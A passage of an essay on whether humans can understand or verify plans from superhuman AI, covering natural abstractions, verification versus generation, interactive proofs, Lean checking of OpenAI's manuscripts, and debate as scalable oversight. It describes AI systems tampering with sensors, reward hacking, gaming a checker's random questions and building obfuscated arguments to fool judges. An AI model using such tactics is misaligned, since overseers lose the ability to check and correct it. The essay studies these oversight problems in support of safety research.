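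Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree partly about what text reveals. Yudkowsky argues in item 32 that words show only the surface of human thought, so a system can't learn the rest by imitating them. Christiano finds this fairly plausible but not obvious. He gave something like 50-50 odds that imitating human thought would be economically competitive by the time AI transforms the world. Christiano's argument weakens as developers train systems more on whether their answers succeed and less on whether those answers resemble what a person would have written.

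Christiano accepts that unintelligible strategies are possible, but doubts that anyone can be confident about when they will appear or how common they will be. In a footnote, he lists difficulties that he considers at least as serious as those Yudkowsky raises. One is that an AI might tamper with the sensors people rely on, using facts or ways of reasoning so unfamiliar that people couldn't recognise the tampering even after studying the proposed actions for a very long time, which would make the strategy strongly uncontainable. Another is that the human way of doing science, even when automated, may be much less efficient than training opaque models of the world. In that case, AI systems might inevitably understand things that people don't, even while trying to help.

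### The natural abstraction hypothesis

If Yudkowsky is right about alien concepts, a program that never learned from people should have few human concepts. AlphaZero never learned from people, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) compared its activations with human chess concepts at different stages of training and found many strong correspondences, although the network started with none of these concepts.

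Alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason to expect AIs and people to share many concepts. Almost nothing on the other side of a room depends on where each molecule of refrigerant in a cooling unit is. Predicting the effects at that distance requires only a few summary quantities, such as the refrigerant's pressure and temperature. According to the hypothesis, most of the world is like this, human concepts mostly pick out these summaries, and many different kinds of mind will learn the same ones because they are useful.

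If this is true, a machine's concepts should usually be ones that people could learn, but not necessarily ones they already have. Pressure was as natural an abstraction in the 10th century as it is today, but the householder didn't know about it. A machine could likewise find natural abstractions before people do and build strategies on them. The hypothesis therefore gives more reason to doubt conceptual closure than to doubt strong uncontainability.

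Some evidence from chess points the other way. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. They tried to tell from its activations whether a position illustrated a human concept, such as control of the centre. Their best method was right about 80–85% of the time in the early layers, but its accuracy typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the network drifts towards alien representations as it computes its move.

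The results don't fully support that conclusion. The early layers are close to the raw board, from which a simple program might also detect control of the centre, so detecting it there doesn't show that the network uses the concept. And just before it chooses a move, the network no longer has to retain all the information that led to the choice. Lomasov and colleagues found a more telling weakness when they tried Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Their method, trained on ordinary chess, spotted a well-placed knight with 84% accuracy in ordinary positions but only 72% in Chess960 ones. This suggests that some of the apparent matches with human concepts depended on familiar arrangements of pieces.

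### Do different networks converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, their representations of reality converge. They gave about a thousand images to vision networks and the images' captions to language models, then found each item's ten nearest neighbours inside each network. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision networks, even though the language models had received only text. The highest overlap was about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

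*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports a version of this idea. The researchers translated one text model's internal codes for documents into another's without using any document for which they had both codes. This would hardly be possible if the two models didn't arrange meanings in similar ways.

But some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić reported in 2026 that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. Once they corrected for this, the convergence in the overall arrangement largely disappeared. Networks still showed significant agreement in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were.

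The evidence suggests partial convergence, but it may overstate how many concepts machines will share with people. Nearly all of these networks learned from photographs and sentences produced by people, so they would tend to pick up human categories even if those categories didn't reflect natural divisions in the world. Two networks can also learn the same concept that no person has noticed, as retina networks from different laboratories may have done. One unfamiliar concept is enough to make a strategy unintelligible, even if people share all the machine's other concepts.

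### Is anything closed to people?

The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that some truths are permanently beyond human understanding. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind closed to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp that property. A monkey can't grasp what an electron is, however long someone spends teaching it. Human brains evolved too, so it would be odd if we were the only species without such limits.

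McGinn's main example is consciousness. You can observe your experiences by introspection, and a surgeon can observe your brain tissue, but neither of you observes the property that connects them. McGinn thinks this property is natural, but that concepts formed from either kind of observation can never capture it. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that any useful strategy is beyond our understanding, because a plan can work on brains without anyone solving the mind–body problem. His more general argument about animals is more relevant here.

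The physicist David Deutsch rejects that argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people universal explainers. He thinks abilities sometimes jump from limited to universal. An adding machine can only add, but a slightly more flexible machine can run any program, so there are no further kinds of computation for it to acquire. Deutsch thinks the ability to create and criticise explanations made a similar jump in people, which is why the monkey is a poor guide to our limits. If a problem needs more memory or speed than a brain has, computers can supply it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has similarly argued that the gap between people and far more capable machines may be one of speed and memory, since a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation that a computer can.

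However, people can follow rules on paper without understanding what the rules achieve. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by looking up symbols in a rule book. Given several thousand years, the householder could likewise work through a program that simulates a refrigeration engineer and produce excellent advice about compressors, but he would know no more about cooling than when he started. Everyone agrees that people could simulate a cleverer mind in this sense, but that doesn't settle whether they could understand what that mind understands.

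This objection is weaker against Deutsch's view than against the argument from computation, because he claims that people can create explanations, not just follow instructions. But his claim has less support, because Turing proved that one machine can run every other machine's programs, and no one has proved anything comparable about explanation. The success of science is some evidence for it, since people have understood things as remote from daily life as quantum mechanics. This evidence has the same flaw as the AlphaZero experiment, though, because the history of science includes only the concepts that people managed to learn.

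A chimpanzee facing an air conditioner shows how large the gap would have to be. It could probably learn to press the switch and expect the room to get cooler, but only because it had seen this happen before. Lessons about pressure wouldn't help, because a chimpanzee can't follow a chain of explanation or ask what a word means. The householder can do both, so he could understand the machine after some lessons. We already have these abilities, so a superintelligence's advantage over us would have to be something else. It might have a further ability that we can't describe for the same reason that a chimpanzee can't describe language, but at present this is only a possibility.

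Differences in speed and memory could still put a concept out of reach in practice. Developers train language models on trillions of words, and someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 230,000 years to read ten trillion. A concept that rests on so much experience may have a short summary that people can learn, as pressure does, but nothing guarantees it. Sharing the work between people helps only partly. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, a basic family of objects in algebra, runs to more than 10,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians, and hardly anyone has a firm grasp of all of it. Yampolskiy's claim that nobody could completely understand some AI decisions could therefore be true in practice even if Deutsch is right that no concept is closed to people in principle.

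Nobody has identified a useful strategy that depends on concepts people cannot learn, but it is hard to see how anyone could. Successfully teaching people a concept shows that they can learn it. If they fail, they may only have needed a better teacher or another year. The most informative experiment would probably be to search what Schut and colleagues discarded for concepts that demonstrably help AlphaZero win, then try to teach them to strong players by several methods over months instead of a few sessions. Repeated failure wouldn't prove that people could not learn a concept, but it would be better evidence than any comparison with chimpanzees.

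## Checking a plan without understanding it

People use many things they don't understand, usually because somebody has tested them. An overseer could treat an AI system's plan the same way, even if the plan relied on concepts that nobody can learn. The overseer needs a way to verify that the plan meets a stated requirement, whether or not anyone knows why it does.

In items 28 to 30 of the list on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues that people can't do this for the plans that matter most. He has in mind a *pivotal act*, an action drastic enough to stop everybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. The argument runs roughly like this:

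1. The AI is smarter than people in the domain where they use it, so it considers options they don't, and they can't foresee all of them.
2. Its outputs pass through the real world, which people only partly understand, before they have the effects that count. Nobody can tell by inspecting an output whether those effects will be good.
3. If people can't already carry out a pivotal act, a plan for one must use something they don't know. At the very least, they didn't know that this sequence of actions leads to the result they want.
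4. People therefore can't work out all the results of the plan from their own knowledge.
5. So no plan is both powerful enough to be pivotal and open to human checking before anyone acts on it.

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 alone. Someone who gives up on a sudoku can still check a finished grid in a minute. A planner who thinks of things you would have missed, like the builder with his wind tower, is uncontainable, but step 4 requires the planner to be strongly uncontainable. Yudkowsky also argues that you couldn't fully check the plans of a hostile *human* as clever as yourself who was trying to fool you. This argument is harder to answer, because a hostile planner can put a flaw where you won't look.

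Christiano replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that the claim is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks it doesn't fit practical experience of research and development, where in virtually every field checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. He is thinking of contributions to alignment research as well as dramatic acts, and he dislikes the notion of a pivotal act.

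*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects eight team members' own opinions of the list. Item 28, on the range of options an AI can search, was among the items they agreed with most, while item 30, on whether people can check a powerful plan, was among the most divisive. Item 29 was in neither group. One researcher strongly agreed with it, especially where people can't easily observe consequences or trace their causes, but another thought people might be able to evaluate the reasoning behind an output instead. Two researchers explained why they rejected item 30. One said that verification is easier than generation, and the other objected to the idea of a pivotal act. Eight people from one team can't settle the matter, but their answers suggest that the main disagreement is over whether people could check what an AI comes up with, since they mostly accept that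 it will think of things people don't.

### Is checking easier than inventing?

How easily people can check a plan they don't understand depends on the task. Wei gives three examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A team of engineers needs years to build a website like Instagram, but any visitor can quickly see whether it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

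John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, has a more extreme example. It is trivial to write a program that halts, such as one that prints the number 1. But no general method can determine whether any given program halts, which is known as the halting problem. Wentworth suspects that people get the impression that checking is easier than solving from NP, a much-studied class of problems. Roughly speaking, a problem is in NP if you can quickly check a correct solution to it. Most computer scientists believe that many of these problems are far harder to solve than to check. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is no guide to problems outside it.

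One critic replied that the comparison is unfair because it sets the easiest program to write against the hardest one to check. The same kind of comparison would make it seem harder to check that a pile of sand is at least six inches high than to make one. Anyone can make a 12-inch pile, but it takes precise instruments to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies. In practice you would ask for a taller pile. Similarly, an employer who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for one where it's obvious. An overseer with this policy would miss some excellent plans but would never have to approve one on trust.

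Another reply, from complexity theory, is that checking an answer to a yes-or-no problem never has to be harder than finding it, because the checker can solve the problem again and compare answers. That is true, but it assumes that the checker is as capable as the solver, so it doesn't help an overseer who could not have found the plan.

Wentworth answered that his example matters most when there is an adversary. To verify that a program is secure, you have to consider every input an attacker might try. He added that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty.

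His critic replied that nobody would dare to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation only requires a meaningful chance of catching a fault. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of catching each attempt at deception. Over 20 attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. That would expose a contractor who cheats habitually, but it offers little protection if the first successful deception is a catastrophe.

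The critic's best point was that proving a large program has no security holes is very hard, but once somebody points out a hole, you can confirm it by breaking in. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that secretly does something malicious. The critic looked at some of the entries and found that even laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly after someone explained it. This is one reason to hope that AI systems could help people supervise other AI systems, for instance by debating in front of a human judge.

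Wentworth wasn't persuaded. He said people would mostly not know about flaws they couldn't recognise even when somebody pointed them out, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence. He also thinks juries are notoriously unreliable, even though each side's lawyer points out the holes in the other's case. The critic suggested testing this by looking for flaws that take an expert an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. That seems sensible, because if there were flaws that nobody could ever confirm, you would expect to find many that are very slow to confirm.

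### Flaws nobody thinks to look for

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to this question. He expects that if he investigated almost any object in his house, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, he would find it worse than it should be in some way that clearly matters to him. He didn't know to look for the flaw when he bought the object, so the manufacturer had no reason to spend money fixing it.

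One of his examples is also an air conditioner. He and Christiano have argued at length about how bad single-hose portable models are. The buyer of one is far better placed to judge it than the 10th-century householder, because he knows what it's for and can feel cold air coming out of it. But he won't notice, just from feeling the air at the vent, that the machine also blows some of the room's air outside through the hose, and that warm outdoor air seeps in through gaps around the doors and windows to replace it.

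A reader objected that when he looks into popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he hadn't appreciated. Wentworth is stating what he expects he would find, not reporting a survey, and he admits that testing the claim properly would take a lot of work. Even if Wentworth is right about refrigerators, they still keep food cold, and people live quite well with goods whose flaws they never noticed.

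Hidden flaws matter more in the plans of an AI system that may not share its overseers' aims. Another reader noted that when an output is hard to verify, the reviewer may know they are unsure, and can then refuse it, or may feel sure but have overlooked something. Rejecting whatever you can't follow protects you only in the first case.

How developers train AI systems may make this worse. Wei expects AI to become best at whatever people can check quickly, cheaply and objectively, because training needs a reliable score. This helps with checking, because the strongest systems will tend to work in domains where tests exist. But a system trained against a test learns to satisfy that test. If the test omits something, such as the warm air seeping in around the door, training doesn't reward the system for getting it right and may reward it for getting it wrong.

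Seeing the outcome doesn't always help either. Wentworth imagines 100 workers who each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is faulty. The product fails, and one worker wonders whether he did his job properly. Suppose each worker gets his part right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The product then works with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After a failure, the chance that this particular worker made a mistake rises only from 1% to 1.6%, so he and his employer learn almost nothing about his work.

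### How to be convinced without understanding

A checker can become almost certain that a precisely stated claim is true without knowing why. Computer scientists do this with *interactive proofs*, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. A powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker checker, who asks randomly chosen questions.

A standard example uses graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if you can turn one into the other just by relabelling its dots. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, with two lines meeting at every dot, but they aren't isomorphic, because the hexagon is in one piece. With bigger graphs the difference can be very hard to spot. Two graphs with 50 dots each have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible relabellings, far too many to try.

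Suppose the prover claims that graphs A and B are not isomorphic. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two, relabels its dots at random, and shows the prover the scrambled copy. The prover has to say which graph it came from. If A and B are not isomorphic, the copy matches only one of them, and a prover with enough computing power will always get it right. If they are isomorphic, a scrambled A looks exactly like a scrambled B, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess, and will be right half the time.

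The checker repeats this k times with fresh coin tosses. A false claim survives all k rounds with probability

(1/2)ᵏ = 2⁻ᵏ,

which for 20 rounds is less than one in a million. A checker who began at even odds would finish at more than a million to one in favour of the claim. Yet the prover has only ever answered "A" or "B", and the checker knew the right answer each time. He can't name a single feature that distinguishes the two graphs.

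In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include some questions about winning positions in chess-like games. So in principle a machine could convince a chess master that a baffling move wins by force, without the master understanding any of the analysis.

*Zero-knowledge proofs* convince the checker while revealing nothing except that the claim is true. Suppose the prover has coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and wants to prove it without revealing the colouring. In each round, the prover swaps the three colours at random and locks each country's colour in its own box. The checker picks a border and opens the boxes for the two countries that share it. If the colours are the same, the prover has cheated.

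If the map has 100 borders and no correct colouring exists, at least one border must have matching colours on both sides, so each round has at least a 1% chance of exposing the prover. The prover's chance of getting through 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With an honest prover, the checker sees only two different colours in random order, which he could have generated himself. By the end he is nearly certain that a correct colouring exists, but he is no better at colouring the map. In practice, encryption replaces the boxes. If the encryption is secure, this method works for every problem in NP, since you can translate any of them into a question about colouring a map.

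Both methods work only if the prover cannot predict the questions. If the prover can see the result of the coin flip that selects the graph, it can answer every question correctly even when the two graphs are isomorphic. A system that understands the checker's computer better than the computer's owners do might find a way to see that result. Both methods also need a claim with an exact meaning, and such claims are easiest to find in mathematics.

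### Proofs that a computer checks

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map. They used a computer to check far more cases than anybody could have checked by hand, and mathematicians were unsure whether to trust the program. The proof wasn't formally verified until 2005, according to the blog post *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*. Thomas Hales' proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, was also hard to check. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees spent years on it and couldn't certify all of it, so Hales set out to have a computer check it.

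A *proof assistant* is a program that does this kind of checking. The most popular one today is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013. Somebody writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It treats the theorem as a kind of specification and the proof as a program that meets it, so it can check proofs much as other software checks code for certain errors.

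The people who write the formal proof don't have to understand it fully either. Fields medalist Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin verified it with only minor corrections, "without fully understanding the proof", according to a presentation from Lean (2026). Once a theorem is in Lean's shared library, anybody can build on it. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) explain that they can do so with full confidence even if they couldn't follow the proof, because Lean checks that they apply the theorem correctly.

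### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, mostly the work of an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the claimed results include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and of a weak version of the Riemann hypothesis.

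Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof.

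Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have been formalised in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expects most of the papers to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean code will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The blogger Zvi is more confident, arguing in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model must be good at checking its own work, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and had found few.

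That is decent evidence, but he was writing soon after the release, and many of the papers are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems on the list and couldn't understand the paper that claimed to solve it. Few people will find errors in papers this hard to follow. With about 4,000 attempts, even a small chance of producing a wrong proof that looks right would yield several such proofs. A complete Lean proof doesn't have this weakness, because its validity doesn't depend on how many attempts failed before it.

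A correct proof can have consequences that nobody has noticed. In December, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University was among the researchers who noticed that one of OpenAI's proofs also settles a harder problem than the one the model had worked on. The harder problem concerns the minimum size of circuits needed for certain computations, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*. The discovery was welcome, but OpenAI had published the proof without knowing that it settled the harder problem.

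### Is it the right theorem?

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains how to check this in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. His version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet it looks right and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

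People would notice this particular mistake, because nobody could prove the false version. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If you accidentally include a condition that no numbers satisfy, your theorem becomes true but applies to nothing, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

An expert can usually spot such errors, but some statements are enormous. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Understanding the Lean statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the most complicated groups. He thinks that by far the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because most mistakes in stating so intricate a classification would probably have made it false, but it is unusual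 for a proof to serve as evidence about what its theorem says.

Buzzard also found that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. A reader who saw only that the paper came with a Lean file would be badly misled about what had been checked.

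The checking process also needs to be checked. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes. Lean itself has had a bug that could let false proofs through. Buzzard expects some people to argue that it could well have more, so a Lean check means little, but he thinks the truth is more subtle. A system rewarded for getting past Lean might find such a bug before people do. Buzzard says people haven't yet carried out all of these checks on OpenAI's papers, although he has no reason to expect failures.

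OpenAI's most famous result, announced in September, is a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, which supports Christiano's view that checking is easier. But *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, people can trust the theorem, but the argument they have been studying to understand it isn't the one that Lean checked.

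Bastounis and his colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose well enough to translate it faithfully is harder than the halting problem. Like the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues, this rules out only a method that works in every case, so a careful reader can still check a particular translation.

Even a precise statement may not be the one people care about. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the Lean code, which a group of physicists later released, proves a weak form of existence. Under the official description of the prize problem, this form doesn't count by itself. If he's right, the announcement could be misleading even if the proof is flawless, and it took someone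 who knew the subject to notice.

### Plans in the physical world

All these methods check a plan against an exact standard, and no such standard exists for a plan to cool a city or cure a disease. The first difficulty is specifying the goal. Wentworth imagines an AI that gives him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him, judged by his own long-term values. Every step might be valid, but he couldn't check the proof's assumptions about his values, because he doesn't understand those values well enough. With a theorem, specialists can at least argue over 5,600 lines of definitions, but nobody has written comparable definitions of what people want from a city.

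The other difficulty is the environment, because a proof about a machine is a proof about a model of it. Thompson's evolved circuit never worked in simulation, so an engineer could in principle have correctly proved that the simulated circuit fails, even though the real one could tell the tones apart. An AI system that knows something its overseers' model leaves out could use it in a harmful plan that would pass every check made against the model.

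Overseers can instead test a plan in the real world, where all of the physics applies whether or not anyone knows it. But the graph checker gains its confidence from 20 quick rounds with fresh coin tosses, whereas a diet trial takes years and people can carry out some plans only once. Yudkowsky stresses this last problem in item 3 of his list, where he argues that people will have to get alignment right on the first try at a dangerous level of capability, because a serious enough failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

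Checking is still of some use. People can often specify *part* of a plan exactly, and could ask for a proof that a chemical plant's control program never opens two particular valves at once. They can also ask AI systems for theorems, programs and designs that they can test at leisure, instead of plans that take effect immediately. Christiano's reply is most convincing for work of this kind. But people can only verify the results they have thought to ask about, so Yudkowsky's argument is strongest where step 4 refers to *all* the results of a plan. The householder could run the cabinet for an afternoon and confirm that it cools the room, but he wouldn't think to test the pipes for leaks of a poisonous gas, because he doesn't know they contain any gas.

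## Supervising systems whose plans people cannot follow

A second visitor, an engineer who stood to gain by exposing a fault in the cabinet, could have helped the householder by telling him about the gas in its pipes and how to test for leaks. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar way to supervise AI systems, called debate, in which a second system argues against the first in front of a judge. Debate is one of the main methods of scalable oversight, the attempt to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

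Supervision matters during training as well as before a plan goes ahead. Developers reward a system for outputs its overseers judge to be good, so an overseer who wrongly approves a harmful plan also teaches the system to produce more plans like it. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for earning a high reward in a way that the system's designers wouldn't want if they understood it.

### Debate

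A debate starts with a question, such as whether a plan is safe. One AI system answers and gives a few claims in support. The other disputes the claim that looks weakest. The first system defends that claim with smaller ones, and they carry on until they disagree about something the judge can check. The judge settles only this last point, and the system that is right about it wins. Developers train both systems to win, hoping that honesty will be the best strategy because a system that lies may have to defend a false claim.

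*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about new code for a large program. The critic claims that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The system that wrote the code defends it by tracing the function step by step. The critic then disputes a step that relies on a library of existing code. The system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the program runs a different version of the library. The judge only has to look up the version and does not need to understand the rest of the code.

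If an argument has a million steps and each round of a debate halves the part in dispute, 20 rounds are enough to reach a single step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses how much of a debate's transcript a judge has to inspect, and concludes that a few human judgments could be enough to oversee even complex tasks.

Debate could also make some strongly uncontainable strategies easier to judge, because the debaters would bring up the background facts the judge needs. An argument about the air conditioner might depend on whether a liquid boils at a lower temperature when the pressure on it falls. The householder could test that with a pump and a jar of warm water. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes the hope that whenever people rely on an answer, a person will have fully understood why it is correct. For that to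 happen, the background facts must break down into pieces a person can check, and the opposing debater must be able to find any false piece.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people debate physics questions, a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, but can only reply that each step has a small chance of containing the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

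Their simplest example is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has any prime factors besides itself. It does, and the honest debater can prove it with a test that detects such numbers without finding their factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that no factor is below X and none is above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but anyone who could always tell which one could also factor the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. The dishonest debater can also say that some step in the honest proof must be wrong but it's hard to tell which.

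Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof. They found no such giveaway in the physics debates. To construct an obfuscated argument, the debater chooses a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, and argues that the claim supports the answer. They repeat this many times, without needing to know which claims are false. If the answer is wrong, they will eventually have enough false assumptions to defend it easily.

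Checking steps at random helps little. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 100 of them has a 10% chance of finding the false one. Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. In the physics debates, an honest argument could have around 30 parts with less than half of it written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a part to side with the honest debater.

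Barnes and Christiano think that experts can justifiably be 90% confident of far more things than they can prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. An expert's reasons may rest on concepts learned from long experience, and an argument that avoids those concepts can be so long and awkward that even the expert can't find its errors. AlphaZero would have this problem if it had to defend one of its bishop moves to a beginner. Debate therefore works worst for strategies whose reasons are too long to follow or depend on concepts the judge lacks.

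### Betting on the flaw

Brown-Cohen and his colleagues designed their protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, so that the honest side can win without finding the flaw in the other side's argument. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and breaks her argument into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each claim is true. Alice then picks one claim and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She breaks that claim into smaller ones, Bob estimates those, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

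Alice bets on whether Bob's probability for a claim is too high or too low, and she gains or loses points in proportion to the size of his error. Suppose her argument needs ten claims to be true, and both players know that one is false but not which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If a person could settle any claim directly, Alice could pick one and bet that Bob was too low. She would have a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 points and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average she would gain nothing. Bob can still say that the argument as a whole fails, because he knows one of the claims is false.

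Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can hold a dishonest Alice's average winnings down in this way, using computing power comparable to hers. They also prove that an honest Alice can win, provided she can answer every smaller question that comes up and her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most

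ρ × ε.

If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion that most studies support it, so ρ = 4. In a chain of 100 steps that all have to hold, ρ is 100, because the conclusion is certain to fail if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and two errors never occur together.

The protocol rejects arguments that aren't stable enough, even correct ones. It would probably reject a 262-move win in chess, because the win fails if even one of Black's replies saves the game. The mathematics also guarantees an honest Alice a reward of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for an argument with d levels of smaller claims. With three levels, that is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/100,000,000 if ρ is 100. Her actual reward could be larger, but training on a reward this small would be very hard.

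So the protocol does more to stop false arguments from winning than to help people recognise true ones. That is the right priority for safety, although it leaves overseers unable to approve many good plans. The theory is still changing. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since proposed another protocol.

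*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can choose which true facts to present and how to frame them. Even a judge who reaches the right answer may adopt an interpretation of the evidence that one debater chose, and carry it into later decisions.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Researchers test debate with judges who are less capable than the debaters. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit when nothing was hidden from the judge. The second finding is more relevant to strong uncontainability, where people can see the whole plan and still can't judge whether it would work.

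Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried again with newer models and nothing hidden. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In one version the stronger model argued for its solution unopposed. In the other, a critic running on the same model could agree or disagree with it. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which is out of 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions:

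| Task | Debater (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

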